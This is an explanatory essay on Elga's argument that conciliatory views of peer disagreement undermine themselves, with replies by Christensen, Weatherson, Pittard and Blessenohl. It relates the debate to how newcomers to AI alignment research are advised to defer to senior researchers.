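# Elga's self-undermining problem for conciliationism and deference on AI risk

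## Peer disagreement, and what newcomers to alignment are told about deference

The epistemology of disagreement is the philosophical study of how far you should change your mind when someone you respect disagrees with you. According to conciliatory views (together, conciliationism), learning of the disagreement should move you at least a little towards the other person's opinion, while according to steadfast views you may often keep your own. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that conciliatory views undermine themselves unless they make an exception for disagreement about disagreement. There is a practical version of this debate in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Newcomers to the field get conflicting advice about whether to adopt senior researchers' beliefs or work out their own.

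Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Carl, study the same weather charts. Ruth ends up with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow, and Carl with 0.2. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Ruth and Carl have the same evidence and, as both know, are about equally good at judging it, which makes them epistemic peers. They then tell each other their credences.

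On the equal weight view, Ruth and Carl should each think the other as likely to be right as themselves. People usually model this by averaging the two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, so both end at 0.5. On a steadfast view, Ruth may stay at or very near 0.8. On the extra weight view, which falls between these two, Ruth gives Carl's judgement some weight, but less than her own. If she gives her own 70% of the weight, she ends at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

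On the right-reasons view, what Carl and Ruth should believe depends on what the charts actually support. Suppose that is 0.2. Then Carl read them correctly and should keep his estimate, while Ruth should lower hers to 0.2, as she should have done before hearing from Carl. The problem is that Ruth also thinks she read the charts correctly.

### Why give way at all?

Carl's number matters to Ruth even though he has no chart that she lacks, because people misread evidence and his reading is a check on hers. The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, gives the example of two friends with equally good records at splitting restaurant bills in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Even opponents of conciliationism typically concede that the first should now be much less confident of $43, and not significantly more confident of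 it than of $45. Her friend's answer gives her information about her own arithmetic but nothing new about the bill.

Evidence of that kind is relevant to some people and not to others. Christensen imagines a 50% chance that he has taken a drug that ruins people's algebraic reasoning without their noticing. He should then trust his answer to an algebra problem far less than usual, but a bystander working on the same problem can ignore the drug.

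The second motive for conciliation is a limit on how Ruth may defend her own view. She might reason that the charts point to rain, that Carl denies it, and that Carl, though usually reliable, has therefore made a mistake this time. Christensen's Independence principle forbids this. When Ruth assesses Carl's opinion about rain to decide whether to revise her own, she may not rely on the reasoning that led her to 0.8. Without some such principle, a layman could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that he is right and so they must be wrong. Ruth may still use anything that doesn't depend on her reading of the charts, such as the fact that Carl has not slept. Christensen thinks the fundamental difference between conciliationists and steadfast philosophers is that the latter allow Ruth to use the disputed reasoning.

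Thomas Kelly, a critic of the equal weight view, argues against it with a case that uses the forecasters' numbers. One peer is at 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, the other is at 0.8, and both move to 0.5. Kelly objects that facts about who believes what have swamped the original evidence. Christensen agrees that this would be very damaging but denies that it follows. He argues that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and does not repair earlier mistakes. Carl is not irrational to end up at 0.5, because he read the charts properly and then took account of a peer's dissent, which happened to be misleading. Ruth, also at 0.5, has responded properly to Carl but not to the charts.

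This seems a good reply, but it makes conciliationism more modest than it first looked. Conciliationism describes which way the disagreement pushes Ruth's belief without settling what she should believe all things considered. Christensen is not sure that someone in her position has any fully rational option while the first mistake stands.

Conciliation also doesn't always mean averaging two credences. Suppose Ruth's credence in a claim is 0.92, which she has already lowered slightly because she knows she sometimes errs, and she learns that Carl has reached 0.91 in much the same way. Averaging would lower her credence, but on Christensen's account she should raise it, because Carl's answer is a sign that she has not blundered.

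### People who are not peers

A newcomer to a field and someone with ten years in it are not peers, so a rule for peers is no help to either. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, offered a more general one. He started from complete deference. On the weather, he treats his local forecaster as what he calls an expert. If P is his credence function and P′ is hers, then for any claim H about the weather

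P(H | she has P′) = P′(H).

If she is at 60% for rain, so is he. Now suppose he knows something she does not, say that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. Then he should treat her as a guru, which means adopting the credence she would have if she had his extra information X:

P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X).

Hardly anyone deserves either treatment without limit. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, Elga would conclude that the forecaster was crazy.

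Most advisers therefore get partial deference, and here Elga restated the equal weight view so that it covers them. When you find out that an adviser disagrees, your probability that you are right should equal your prior probability that you would be right, given a disagreement in these circumstances:

P_after(I am right) = P_prior(I am right | we disagree, in circumstances C).

"Prior" here refers to what you think once you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of the adviser's reasoning, not to what you thought earlier. The circumstances C can include hot weather, if you know that your friend cannot think straight in the heat, or the fact that her answer strikes you as insane, as when one diner calculates the share of a modest meal as $28 and the other as $280. They cannot include the detailed argument that led you to your conclusion, because weighing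 it would mean judging the disputed question again.

An epistemic peer is somebody you think, before a dispute, would be 50% likely to be right if the two of you disagreed. For a superior the figure is above 50%, and for an inferior it is below. So a newcomer who would have given a senior researcher an 80% chance of being right in any dispute between them should give herself 20% when one arises. How convincing her own argument feels makes no difference, unless she has some record of being right more often when her arguments feel that way. In the forecasting office, a trainee whose estimate was 0.8, and who trusted her chief to that degree, would come down to roughly 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if his estimate was 0.2. The sum is only a rough guide. Elga points out that his view is not a general rule for averaging opinions, partly because the same person can be your peer in arithmetic and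 less than your peer on euthanasia.

Elga argues for the view with an example about horse races. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of races without learning the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy, and would be extremely confident that she is the better judge, though she has only compared her verdicts with his. Elga calls this absurd, even if she really is the better judge. A similar argument rules out giving a peer more weight than yourself. So if a newcomer is to rank herself below a senior researcher, she needs some basis other than their disagreement, such as track record or training.

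The obvious objection to the equal weight view is that it makes you spineless. Thoughtful people disagree about nearly every contested matter in politics and philosophy, and the view seems to require you to suspend judgement on all of them. Elga replies that you seldom count your opponents on such matters as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls and whether rights matter much in ethics. Even setting abortion aside, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion.

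That rescues the view from spinelessness by letting Ann judge Beth's reliability using opinions that Beth also disputes. This may be the same question-begging that Independence was supposed to stop, extended to more questions. The approach is also of little use to beginners, who have not yet formed views on the neighbouring questions and so have no such grounds for judging anyone less reliable.

Elga separates the question of how good an adviser's judgement is from the question of what to do with her opinion once you have answered the first. He answers only the second, and sets the first aside as huge, difficult and different for every domain. Much of the disagreement about deference in alignment is about the first question.

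### The advice in alignment

People in alignment distinguish deference, which is adopting a belief because somebody else holds it, from having an inside view, which is an opinion built on your own detailed understanding of the arguments. In the early 2020s newcomers often heard that they needed an inside view. In *How I formed my own views about AI safety*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2022) wrote that he took this message to heart and nearly gave up on the field because of it. Of the reasons for having an inside view, he found least convincing the claim that it leads to truer beliefs. It did not seem hard to him to find people who were smarter than he was and had thought about each problem for longer, and to believe what they believed, especially if he averaged the views of several of them. He was happy to do this on biosecurity.

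Nanda's reasons were motivation and the quality of research. He asked readers to imagine ten good safety researchers who all believe different things. A sensible outsider gives each a 10% chance of being right, but will get much more done by picking one at random, adopting that person's outlook completely and working on that agenda. The outsider gives the ten views equal weight in belief while acting on only one. Nanda also separated belief from action in his own case, trying to form his own views but deferring a lot on big decisions. He also told readers that they were allowed to disagree with impressive people.

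Nanda has since changed his mind about his own specialty, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand AI models from their internal workings. He now runs the Google DeepMind team that works on it. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said he had once hoped to fully reverse-engineer models but had come to see the work as one useful tool among many. This doesn't retract what he wrote about deference, but anyone who had adopted his earlier hope without the reasons behind it would have had to wait for him to announce the change.

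The MATS programme, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, told its scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn their mentors' models of the problem without deferring to them. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, took seriously the risk that scholars might defer to their mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined. One month into the in-person phase, scholars had to submit a plan that set out the threat they were targeting and how their project would help.

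A commenter on the post thought this had the emphasis wrong. The commenter argued that if alignment is making any progress, there will be more and more experienced people from whom beginners should expect to learn, and to whom they should defer at least at first. The commenter blamed some of the naive opinion that worried MATS on too little deference, with beginners picking up their research taste from other beginners, and wanted more mentors who do not think of deference as bad. The reply on behalf of MATS said that the field fills up with overconfident novices if nobody absorbs the experts' models, and gets stuck in its existing paradigms if everybody absorbs them and defers. Kidd's later post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, gives less weight to the fear that fast growth dilutes the field, and notes that the frontier AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year regardless, but it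 does not change the advice on mentors.

A more recent and sharper case against deference comes from someone who had held one-to-one conversations with roughly 75 fellows on AI safety and governance programmes. The author reports that a large fraction of them could not reconstruct the argument that AI is dangerous without appealing to authority. The author attributes this to fellowships that last only 8 to 12 weeks, mentors with their own agendas, and the fact that a finished paper helps fellows get a job while better understanding is hard to demonstrate. Newcomers can get by for a while on the recommendations of established organisations, but the author argues that deferral "has a ceiling", because the researchers who matter most have built their own models and found what others missed. The evidence is impressionistic, with no count of how many fellows could reconstruct the argument, and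 the sample leans towards governance, where the author holds the view more firmly. The author also grants that understanding may come from doing research rather than before it.

Much of this is compatible with what Nanda wrote. A beginner could accept the ceiling, which concerns who produces the best research, and still put 80% on the senior researcher in a dispute. The conflict is over how far senior people in alignment deserve that 80%. To judge this, Nanda proposed asking how much feedback experts get from the world and whether they would find out if they were wrong. He was more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, whose proofs either work or fail. The critic of deference says that alignment's feedback loops are terrible and its basic questions unsettled. If that is correct, then by Nanda's test the field's senior figures should get less deference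 than experts in a mature science.

Agreement among many people is also weaker evidence than it seems if they didn't form their views independently. Elga thinks that 99 peers who have each assessed a question independently should swamp your own opinion. Nanda worried about cases where people haven't done this. In his example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters, Bob doubts Alice but is impressed that two people agree, and Charlie then sees three people who agree. If fifty people in a field hold a belief only because the same three senior researchers hold it, a newcomer has about three opinions to weigh.

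This advice is itself the opinion of people a newcomer has some reason to trust. Suppose she decides to believe whatever most senior researchers believe, then asks them how she should form her beliefs. If most of them tell her to stop deferring and think for herself, applying her rule means concluding that the rule is wrong. She can avoid that conclusion only by making an exception for the question of whether to follow the rule.

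## Elga's argument that conciliatory views undermine themselves

The newcomer's rule eventually leads her to drop it, and this problem isn't specific to alignment. Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, argues that it affects every conciliatory view that applies to all subjects without exception. Elga's preprint of the chapter is dated October 2007, the year his defence of the equal weight view appeared. He considers two arguments against conciliatory views, rejects one and accepts the other.

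### The stubborn friend

The argument he rejects is one he had often heard in conversation. Suppose that Carl never changes his mind because somebody disagrees with him, and that Ruth knows this. She starts at 0.8 for rain and he is at 0.2, so she averages and comes down to 0.5. Carl stays at 0.2. They still disagree, so she averages again and reaches 0.35, then 0.275. After n rounds she is at

0.2 + 0.6 × (1/2)^n,

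which gets as close to 0.2 as you like. If she gives her own opinion 70% of the weight, she only moves more slowly (0.62, 0.49, 0.41 and so on) to the same place. Conciliation would then require her to concede everything to Carl just because he is stubborn, which is implausible.

Elga replies that no sensible conciliatory view works like this. He imagines a group of advisers who always agree with one another. If you respect their judgement, learning that one of them disagrees with you should make you less confident. Learning that a second one disagrees should make no further difference, because you already knew what she would think. If two friends almost always think alike, the second friend's dissent should have a tiny effect. In general, another opinion should change your confidence only to the extent that you consider it independent of the opinions you have already taken into account.

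The same goes for one stubborn person at different times. Ruth could predict in the first round that Carl would say 0.2 in the second, so when he does, she learns nothing. She should go to 0.5 and stay there. Elga points out that the equal weight view already has this consequence, because it tells you to adopt a prior conditional probability. Let H be the claim that it will rain and D the claim that Carl will repeat his 0.2. If Ruth is certain of D in advance, P(D) = 1, and so

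P(H | D) = P(H and D) / P(D) = P(H).

Learning D leaves her where she was. Elga treats advisers with a known policy of conceding very little in much the same way.

The reply depends on Ruth knowing that Carl is stubborn. If she had expected him to come down to 0.5 as well, his refusal would give her new information, though perhaps more about his attitude to disagreement than about the rain. Even then, she wouldn't have to halve the gap every time he repeats himself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, gives his own version of the stubborn-friend argument and doubts that there is a principled reason to apply the equal weight view only once, but Elga's point about predictable opinions seems to provide one.

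### A magazine that recommends its rival

The argument Elga accepts begins from the fact that people also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Suppose Ruth is conciliatory about everything, and a friend whose judgement she respects tells her that he now holds a steadfast view. According to her own view, she should move part of the way towards his, and therefore away from hers. So in some situations a conciliatory view calls for its own rejection.

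It is less obvious why this is a defect. People usually admire someone who is willing to give up a view under criticism, and a theory that made room for this might seem all the better for it. Elga's answer is that a view of this kind gives inconsistent advice, which he explains with an example about magazines. *Consumer Reports* is an American magazine that rates appliances. Pretend that it also rates consumer magazines, and that readers find the following advice in it and in a rival, *Smart Shopper*:

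1. *Consumer Reports*: "Buy only toaster X."
2. *Smart Shopper*: "Buy only toaster Y."
3. *Consumer Reports*: "Follow the advice of *Smart Shopper*."

A reader of *Consumer Reports* who follows the first piece of advice buys only toaster X. If she follows the third, she looks up what *Smart Shopper* recommends and buys only toaster Y. She can't do both, so *Consumer Reports* has given her conflicting advice. The conflict arises because the magazines recommend different toasters. If *Smart Shopper* had also recommended X, *Consumer Reports* could have praised it without giving conflicting advice. Elga therefore limits his claim to competing magazines, meaning ones that offer contrary advice about appliances.

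He then makes the same point about belief, with an argument adapted from an essay by the philosopher Hartry Field, *Apriority as an Evaluative Notion* (2000). An inductive method is a person's whole set of rules for what to believe given a course of experience. You can picture it as a very long table, with every possible course of experience on the left and a state of belief on the right. After some initial experience, two methods are competitors if they give contrary recommendations for some experience that might come next. Suppose that M and N are two such methods:

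1. Method M: on seeing lightning and then a rainbow, adopt belief state X.
2. Method N: on seeing lightning and then a rainbow, adopt belief state Y.
3. Method M: on seeing lightning, stop following M and start following N.

Suppose someone who follows M sees lightning and then a rainbow. M's first line requires her to be in belief state X. But its third line has already required her to switch to method N, which requires her to be in belief state Y. Nobody can be in both states at once, so M gives her incompatible instructions for the same course of experience.

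She cannot remove the conflict by following M until the lightning and N from then on. If M prescribes that switch, its entry for lightning followed by a rainbow should be Y, and the first line misdescribes it. M and N would then agree about this sequence, and if they agreed about every other sequence that begins with lightning, M would not be recommending a competitor at all. An inductive method can prescribe big changes in how you treat evidence, such as no longer trusting your eyes after a bad eye test, as long as its entries for everything you see after the test reflect the change. Elga's argument rules out only a method that has one response to a sequence in its own table and also endorses a table with a different response to it.

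Elga argues that Ruth's view on disagreement is only part of her inductive method, which covers every topic, including how to respond when a friend disagrees and which inductive method to use. Call her view V and her whole method M. Since V is part of M, if V calls for rejecting V after a certain conversation, so does M. Rejecting V also means rejecting M, because M without V is a different method. A self-undermining view on disagreement therefore makes the whole method self-undermining.

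Elga acknowledges that little of this was entirely new. He took the magazine analogy from Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). Lewis asked how to choose an inductive method when you need one even to estimate which is most accurate. He compared this to choosing among consumer magazines that all rank one another, where you must already trust one before you can look up which is best. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. If you trust a method that isn't immodest, you should follow its estimate and trust a rival instead, so your trust in it can't be stable. Elga goes further, arguing that such a method contradicts itself.

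Elga first came across the self-undermining objection to conciliatory views in an unpublished early draft of Kelly's paper on disagreement, which discussed the objection without endorsing it. Weatherson raised it independently in a note written around New Year 2007. Littlejohn also considers a 2000 work by Alvin Plantinga an important statement of the objection, but finds Elga's more detailed.

### Giving up only part of the view

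People rarely adopt a respected friend's view immediately. A conciliatory person who hears a friend defend a steadfast view would more naturally become unsure which of them is right. Her view would then require her to reject it only partly, which sounds much less paradoxical.

Elga deals with this in a long note. He argues that when you change your mind about how to respond to disagreement, you should respond to later disagreements accordingly. Someone who has moved some of her confidence from a conciliatory view to a rival will handle the next dispute a little differently from someone who hasn't. The change is smaller than a full conversion would bring, but it is still a change of inductive method, and with some rivals it is a change to a competing method. The argument about M and N then applies as before.

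Weatherson's version of the argument puts numbers on this. Two baseball fans, Apollo and Telemachus, have heard the same rumours about whether an injured player will be fit for tonight's game. Apollo's credence that he will play is 0.7, which is what the rumours support, and Telemachus's is 0.3. Apollo believes the equal weight view, so he moves to 0.5. But of four friends who are peers on such questions, only two accept the equal weight view, Apollo among them, while the other two hold the right-reasons view. By the equal weight view's own standard, then, Apollo should have a credence of only 0.5 in the equal weight view. The right-reasons view says that he should have stayed at 0.7. If he treats the two views as he would treat two experts he trusts equally, his credence that the player will play should be

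0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6.

The equal weight view gives 0.5 when applied directly to the baseball dispute. He could reach 0.5 by both routes only if he were certain of the equal weight view, but according to that view, he should not be certain of it while his friends reject it.

One might hope that Apollo could find some intermediate level of confidence at which everything balances. In comments he added in 2011, Weatherson worked out how high it could be. Suppose that Apollo finds the arguments for the equal weight view completely compelling. The right-reasons view then tells him to be certain of it, while the equal weight view tells him to be at 0.5 because his peers disagree. If c is his credence in the equal weight view, and he weights each piece of advice by his confidence in the view that gives it, then

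c = 0.5 × c + 1 × (1 − c),

which gives c = 2/3. This is the best he can do, even though he thinks the arguments for the view are conclusive. On the baseball question he would end up at about 0.57, still above the 0.5 that the view prescribes. Weatherson doesn't himself believe that rational credences must balance in this way, but he thinks most defenders of the equal weight view would find it hard to deny.

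In both versions, doubts about a rule have to affect how you apply it. Bradley (2019), in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, points out that Elga's argument tacitly assumes it is never rational to believe something while believing you should not believe it. If that were sometimes rational, Apollo could keep his credence at 0.5 while doubting the view that led him to it.

The section of Elga's chapter headed as a reply to the problem consists of two sentences: "There is no good reply. Conciliatory views stand refuted."

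This argument refutes fewer people than it seems to. Elga notes that Richard Feldman, another philosopher sympathetic to conciliation, claimed only that you should suspend judgement in some range of hard cases, and that Christensen claimed only that you should move towards your friend's opinion in a great many. The argument doesn't even refute Elga's own equal weight view when that view is stated exactly, as a constraint on conditional probabilities. The constraint allows you to give some claims a probability of 1, which conditioning on a disagreement can't lower. You could therefore remain certain of the equal weight view whoever disagreed, though that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that peers' opinions deserve equal weight.

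### Why the exception need not be ad hoc

The obvious repair is a self-exemption, a clause that stops a rule for forming beliefs from applying to the question of whether the rule is correct. Ruth would move towards Carl's opinion about the rain but not towards his opinion about disagreement. When Elga first mentions this repair, he says it looks arbitrary. Disagreement is a hard and controversial topic, and if Ruth should listen to peers about other hard topics, she needs some reason not to listen to them about this one. Weatherson asked why conciliationists who are willing to hold firm about the equal weight view should not also hold firm about some ordinary disputed question.

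Two other views seem to need no special clause. On what Elga calls the stubborn view, disagreement is never a reason to change your mind about anything, including the stubborn view itself. The right-reasons view, which Elga finds more plausible, also avoids the problem. If your original evidence strongly supports the right-reasons view, and you believe it for that reason, a respected adviser's dissent should leave your confidence in it unchanged. Kelly (2006), in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, took this attitude to his own critics. He found it somewhat unsettling that many people rejected his view that disagreement is not a good reason for scepticism, but thought he would be less troubled if he were more rational. Elga calls the stubborn and right-reasons views uncompromising, and he takes Weatherson to suggest that the self-undermining problem favours them.

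Elga thinks this misidentifies the source of the problem. The argument about M and N doesn't depend on disagreement, and it applies to any fundamental method, which Elga, following Field, defines as one whose application no other method governs or evaluates. He concludes that to be consistent, a fundamental method "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". Field's essay was about knowledge that doesn't depend on experience. According to Janvid's *Empirical Indefeasibility and Nonfactuality*, one of the essay's main theses was that some rules cannot be defeated by any experience.

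Elga's argument requires only fundamental methods to support themselves, meaning those for which there is nothing further to consult. Suppose Ruth habitually trusts the office radar. She can learn that it is faulty and stop trusting it without contradicting herself, because her wider ways of judging evidence determine when she should drop the habit. Elga illustrates the point with a consumer magazine, though, as Bradley notes, a real one isn't fundamental either.

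In Elga's example, *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. A reader complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters and cars but make an ad hoc exception for themselves. The editors reply that they present their toaster and car recommendations as good ones, so they can't consistently claim that a magazine with contrary recommendations is better. Publishing those recommendations therefore commits them to ranking themselves first.

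A view on disagreement can use the same defence. Anyone who advises Ruth to move towards Carl's opinion about the rain is presenting this as the right response to his dissent, and can't consistently also advise her to follow contrary advice. Elga therefore proposes a partly conciliatory view, which calls for compromise on many topics but not on how to respond to disagreement. Ruth would still lower her confidence about the rain to 0.5. If Carl then argued that she should have stayed at 0.8, she could listen to his reasons, but the mere fact that he disagreed would not weaken her confidence in the partly conciliatory view.

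Weatherson describes the resulting position by sorting disputes into levels. The bottom level contains ordinary disputes, such as whether the injured player will play, the next contains disputes about how to handle those, and so on without end. Elga's proposal amounts to applying the equal weight view at the bottom level and the right-reasons view at every higher one. In the baseball example, Apollo could then keep his credence at 0.5 and be certain that he was right to do so.

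This is also why the self-undermining problem doesn't support the stubborn and right-reasons views. People who hold those views must also stay firm when someone disputes the view itself. This firmness follows from the views' general rules for disagreement on any topic, while the partly conciliatory view has to include it as a separate rule. But on Elga's account, all of these views need it to be consistent. That requirement doesn't settle whether Ruth should be equally firm about the rain.

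Nor is supporting itself much of an achievement for a method. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who, when asked whether her crystal ball was reliable, looked into it and saw the answer "Yes". He also found a more respectable case among some simple rules for learning from samples, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. If you have examined s things and s_i of them belong to a certain kind, out of k possible kinds, these rules set your credence that the next thing will belong to it at

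(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where a larger λ makes you slower to learn from the sample. With a standard measure of accuracy, Lewis proved that for any given sample exactly one of these rules is immodest. When everything in the sample is of the same kind, it is the rule with λ = 0. After examining a single thing, someone who followed that rule would be certain that the next one was of the same kind, which Lewis thought plainly unreasonable. He went on treating immodesty as something every adequate method needs, but held that immodest methods must compete among themselves on other grounds. By the same standard, someone who wants Ruth to give way about the rain still has to rely on cases like the restaurant bill.

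## Replies to the argument and to the self-exemption

Conciliationists need Elga's self-exemption only if their view contradicts itself. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) argues that conciliationism alone does not contradict itself, because Ruth could doubt the view, as it requires, and still follow it by keeping her credence in rain at 0.5.

To get a contradiction, Elga must also assume that your confidence in a claim should fit your beliefs about how much confidence is rational (a level-connection principle). Bradley pointed out much the same assumption.

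Conciliationists can't comfortably deny that doubts about whether a credence is rational should affect the credence itself. Ruth listened to Carl because she worried that she had misread the charts and that 0.8 was therefore not the rational credence. If that worry had no bearing on her credence, she could keep it at 0.8 while thinking that was probably too high, and Carl's disagreement would give her no reason to change it. Christensen, who credits Weatherson with this point, therefore still considers the argument a very powerful challenge.

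### Connie and Steadman

Weatherson connected the levels by weighting each view's advice by the baseball fan's confidence in it. On this approach, if your confidence is divided between rules A and B, your credence in any claim p should be

cr(p) = cr(A) × A_p + cr(B) × B_p,

where A_p and B_p are the credences in p that the two rules recommend, and cr(A) and cr(B) are your credences that each rule is correct.

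Christensen tries this out on Connie, a conciliationist, and Steadman, who holds a steadfast view. Connie considers Steadman her equal in philosophy. Her credence in conciliationism is 0.99, he is just as confident of his own view, and a day of discussion moves neither of them. Connie therefore drops to about 0.5. But she now gives the steadfast view half her confidence, and on that view she should have stayed at 0.99. The formula moves her to

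0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75.

Since she now finds conciliationism more credible, she should give more weight to its recommendation of 0.5:

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.99 ≈ 0.62.

Further rounds give about 0.68 and 0.65, and she settles just below 2/3. The philosopher Matt Weiner showed in a 2007 blog post that if she starts out certain, she settles at exactly 2/3, the figure Weatherson also reached.

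So the adjustments do come to an end, but Christensen thinks there is something wrong with the formula that produced them. If c is Connie's present credence in conciliationism, the formula tells her to move to

0.5c + 0.99(1 − c) = 0.99 − 0.49c.

The more likely Connie thinks conciliationism is, the less confident of it she should become, and the same goes for the steadfast view. She can see this, and it is hard to believe that she would be reasonable to go along with it.

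The reversal happens only when p is the correctness of one of the rules, so it doesn't affect Weatherson's 0.6 for the injured baseball player. It also doesn't defend conciliationism against Elga's argument, which requires only a weaker claim than this formula, namely that rational doubts about a rule should reduce its influence on your other beliefs to some extent.

### Ten minutes' thought

Elga's argument also counts against principles far weaker than conciliationism, such as one that Christensen calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you have thought about a complex issue for ten minutes and decided that some claim is true. You then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought long and hard about it and have independently and unanimously decided that it is false. According to Minimal Humility, you should become less confident, and hardly anyone would deny this. But the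 claim could be Minimal Humility itself. The principle would then require you to lose confidence in it, which is enough for Elga's argument to apply.

The problem also arises without disagreement. You might learn that somebody had brainwashed you into a philosophical view, using a drug that also left you feeling clear-headed. Any general principle that requires you to doubt the view will sometimes require you to doubt the principle itself. Most steadfast philosophers face the same problem, because they usually grant that disagreement gives some reason to doubt a view. The philosopher Bryan Frances concludes that something must be wrong with the objection, since some principle of this kind is probably true.

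Elga could reply that Minimal Humility needs a self-exemption too, since he thinks every fundamental method needs one. But that exemption would let someone who had thought about Minimal Humility for ten minutes stay certain of it even when cleverer people who had studied it for years all disagreed. The principle was supposed to rule out that kind of behaviour.

Frances proposes suspending judgement on whether conciliationism is true but following it as a rule of thumb, because he considers it closer to the truth than steadfast views. Christensen answers that steadfast philosophers also deny that it is closer to the truth. To avoid being confident that conciliationism is true, Frances would have to stay confident of another disputed claim.

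### Certainty about the exempted view

Christensen grants that Elga has a general reason for the self-exemption and doesn't press the charge that it is ad hoc. He objects to what people who adopt the partly conciliatory view would have to think about themselves. Elga suggests that they give the view probability 1. They will have reached it through ordinary philosophical reasoning about the arguments for and against conciliation, the argument about inductive methods, and the case for the exemption. They know they often go wrong in such reasoning, and philosophers they rank above themselves may reject the view.

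Defenders of the partly conciliatory view need to explain how they could be right where better philosophers are wrong. Nothing about the topic makes it likely that they reason unusually well about disagreement. If they say they were lucky, they need some basis for being certain that the luck was theirs. The obvious basis is that the arguments really do support their view, so those who reject it must have made a mistake. But Independence forbids this same reasoning when Ruth uses it against Carl.

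This seems the most serious objection to Elga's proposal, because it relies only on what conciliationists already accept. Elga can still answer that a consistent method must exempt itself, so Christensen has to explain how it could avoid doing so.

### Ideals that conflict

Christensen's explanation is that rationality involves several ideals, and nobody can always satisfy all of them. One is to respect evidence that you have made a mistake, even when you haven't. Another is to match your confidence to your beliefs about what the evidence supports. Together they yield conciliationism, Minimal Humility and similar principles. But when Ruth gets good evidence against conciliationism, the two ideals conflict. If she lets her doubts raise her credence in rain above 0.5, she gives Carl's dissent less weight than it deserves. If she stays at 0.5, she holds a credence that she thinks may well be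 too low. On his account, both ideals are correct, and she falls short of one of them whatever she does.

He argues that he did not invent this kind of conflict to escape Elga's argument. A doctor might reach a confident diagnosis, then learn that she is severely sleep-deprived, that drugs are distorting her judgement, and that many sober clinicians have reached a conflicting diagnosis from the same tests. Staying as confident as before would be irrational, even if she had read the tests correctly. But if she lowers her confidence, she departs from what the tests support. Two ideals conflict here even though no rule is being applied to itself.

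Christensen's view makes the theory of rational belief less tidy. Probability theory requires credence 1 in every logical truth, but he thinks that if an expert logician mistakenly tells you that some logical truth isn't one, your most rational credence in it may be lower than 1. He admits that his view might look like a general-purpose excuse for incoherence. He answers that the conflicts all arise from people critically assessing their own thinking, where some incoherence is least surprising.

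Another drawback is that the view gives little practical guidance. It leaves open which ideal Ruth should sacrifice in a given case, so Weatherson's baseball fan can't use it to decide whether to settle at 0.5 or 0.6.

In the abstract of a talk at UMass Amherst, Christensen argues that it can be rational to believe something while also believing that it is irrational to do so, a combination philosophers call epistemic akrasia. If he is right, Ruth has less reason to change her credence in rain when she comes to doubt conciliationism. In an interview with 3:16, Christensen said that excellent epistemologists' opposition to conciliationism had made him significantly less confident in it, but that he suspected he was still a bit more confident than it allows.

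### Is the exemption arbitrary?

In *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, Blessenohl (2015) presses the charge that Christensen set aside. The usual reason for Ruth to move towards Carl is that his dissent is evidence that she has made a mistake, and this seems to apply equally when they disagree about conciliationism. If she should still stand firm there, the reasoning leads to a wrong answer in at least one case, so Elga's followers can't simply keep using it to show that she should give way about the rain. Elga explained why a view on disagreement must stand firm about itself, but not how that fits with the usual arguments for giving way about everything else.

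John Pittard tried to fill this gap in *Resolute Conciliationism* (2015). He takes the motive for conciliation to be deference, by which he means giving a peer's views as much weight as your own. As Blessenohl sets out the argument, Ruth can defer to Carl in her credence, by moving it towards his, or in her reasoning, by not relying on premises he rejects. Suppose Ruth is nearly certain of conciliationism and Carl rejects it. If she lowers her credence to 0.5 because of conciliationism, she defers in her credence but not in her reasoning, since she is relying on a premise he rejects. If she keeps her credence where it is, she defers in her reasoning but not in her credence.

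Pittard sees no reason to rank either kind of deference above the other. So a commitment to deference gives Ruth no reason to lower her credence in conciliationism, and she can keep it because of the other arguments for the view. This holds whether Carl accepts a steadfast view or the right-reasons view, because in both cases he rejects the premise she would need.

Blessenohl objects that conciliationists give way because disagreement is evidence of error, and that this reason doesn't support treating the two kinds of deference as equals. Suppose you have found a book of facts reliable, then come across a sentence in it stating that everything in the book is fictitious. The sentence undermines itself, but it would still be irrational to trust the book exactly as before. You might safely ignore a sentence that undermined only itself, but this one also casts doubt on everything else in the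 book. Similarly, Carl's rejection of conciliationism is evidence against relying on disagreement in general, so Ruth should become at least a little less confident in conciliationism.

Pittard's defence also runs into difficulty if Carl merely has doubts. Suppose that Ruth's credence in conciliationism is 1, while Carl's is 0.7, with the other 0.3 in a steadfast view. Since Carl doesn't reject conciliationism, Ruth can rely on it without failing to defer to him in her reasoning. So nothing stops her from averaging:

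0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

That leaves 0.15 for the steadfast view, according to which she should have stayed at 1. Mixing the two pieces of advice gives

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 1 ≈ 0.87.

(Blessenohl prints 0.92, apparently a slip.) She again has conflicting instructions, 0.85 directly and 0.87 indirectly, which the exemption was meant to prevent.

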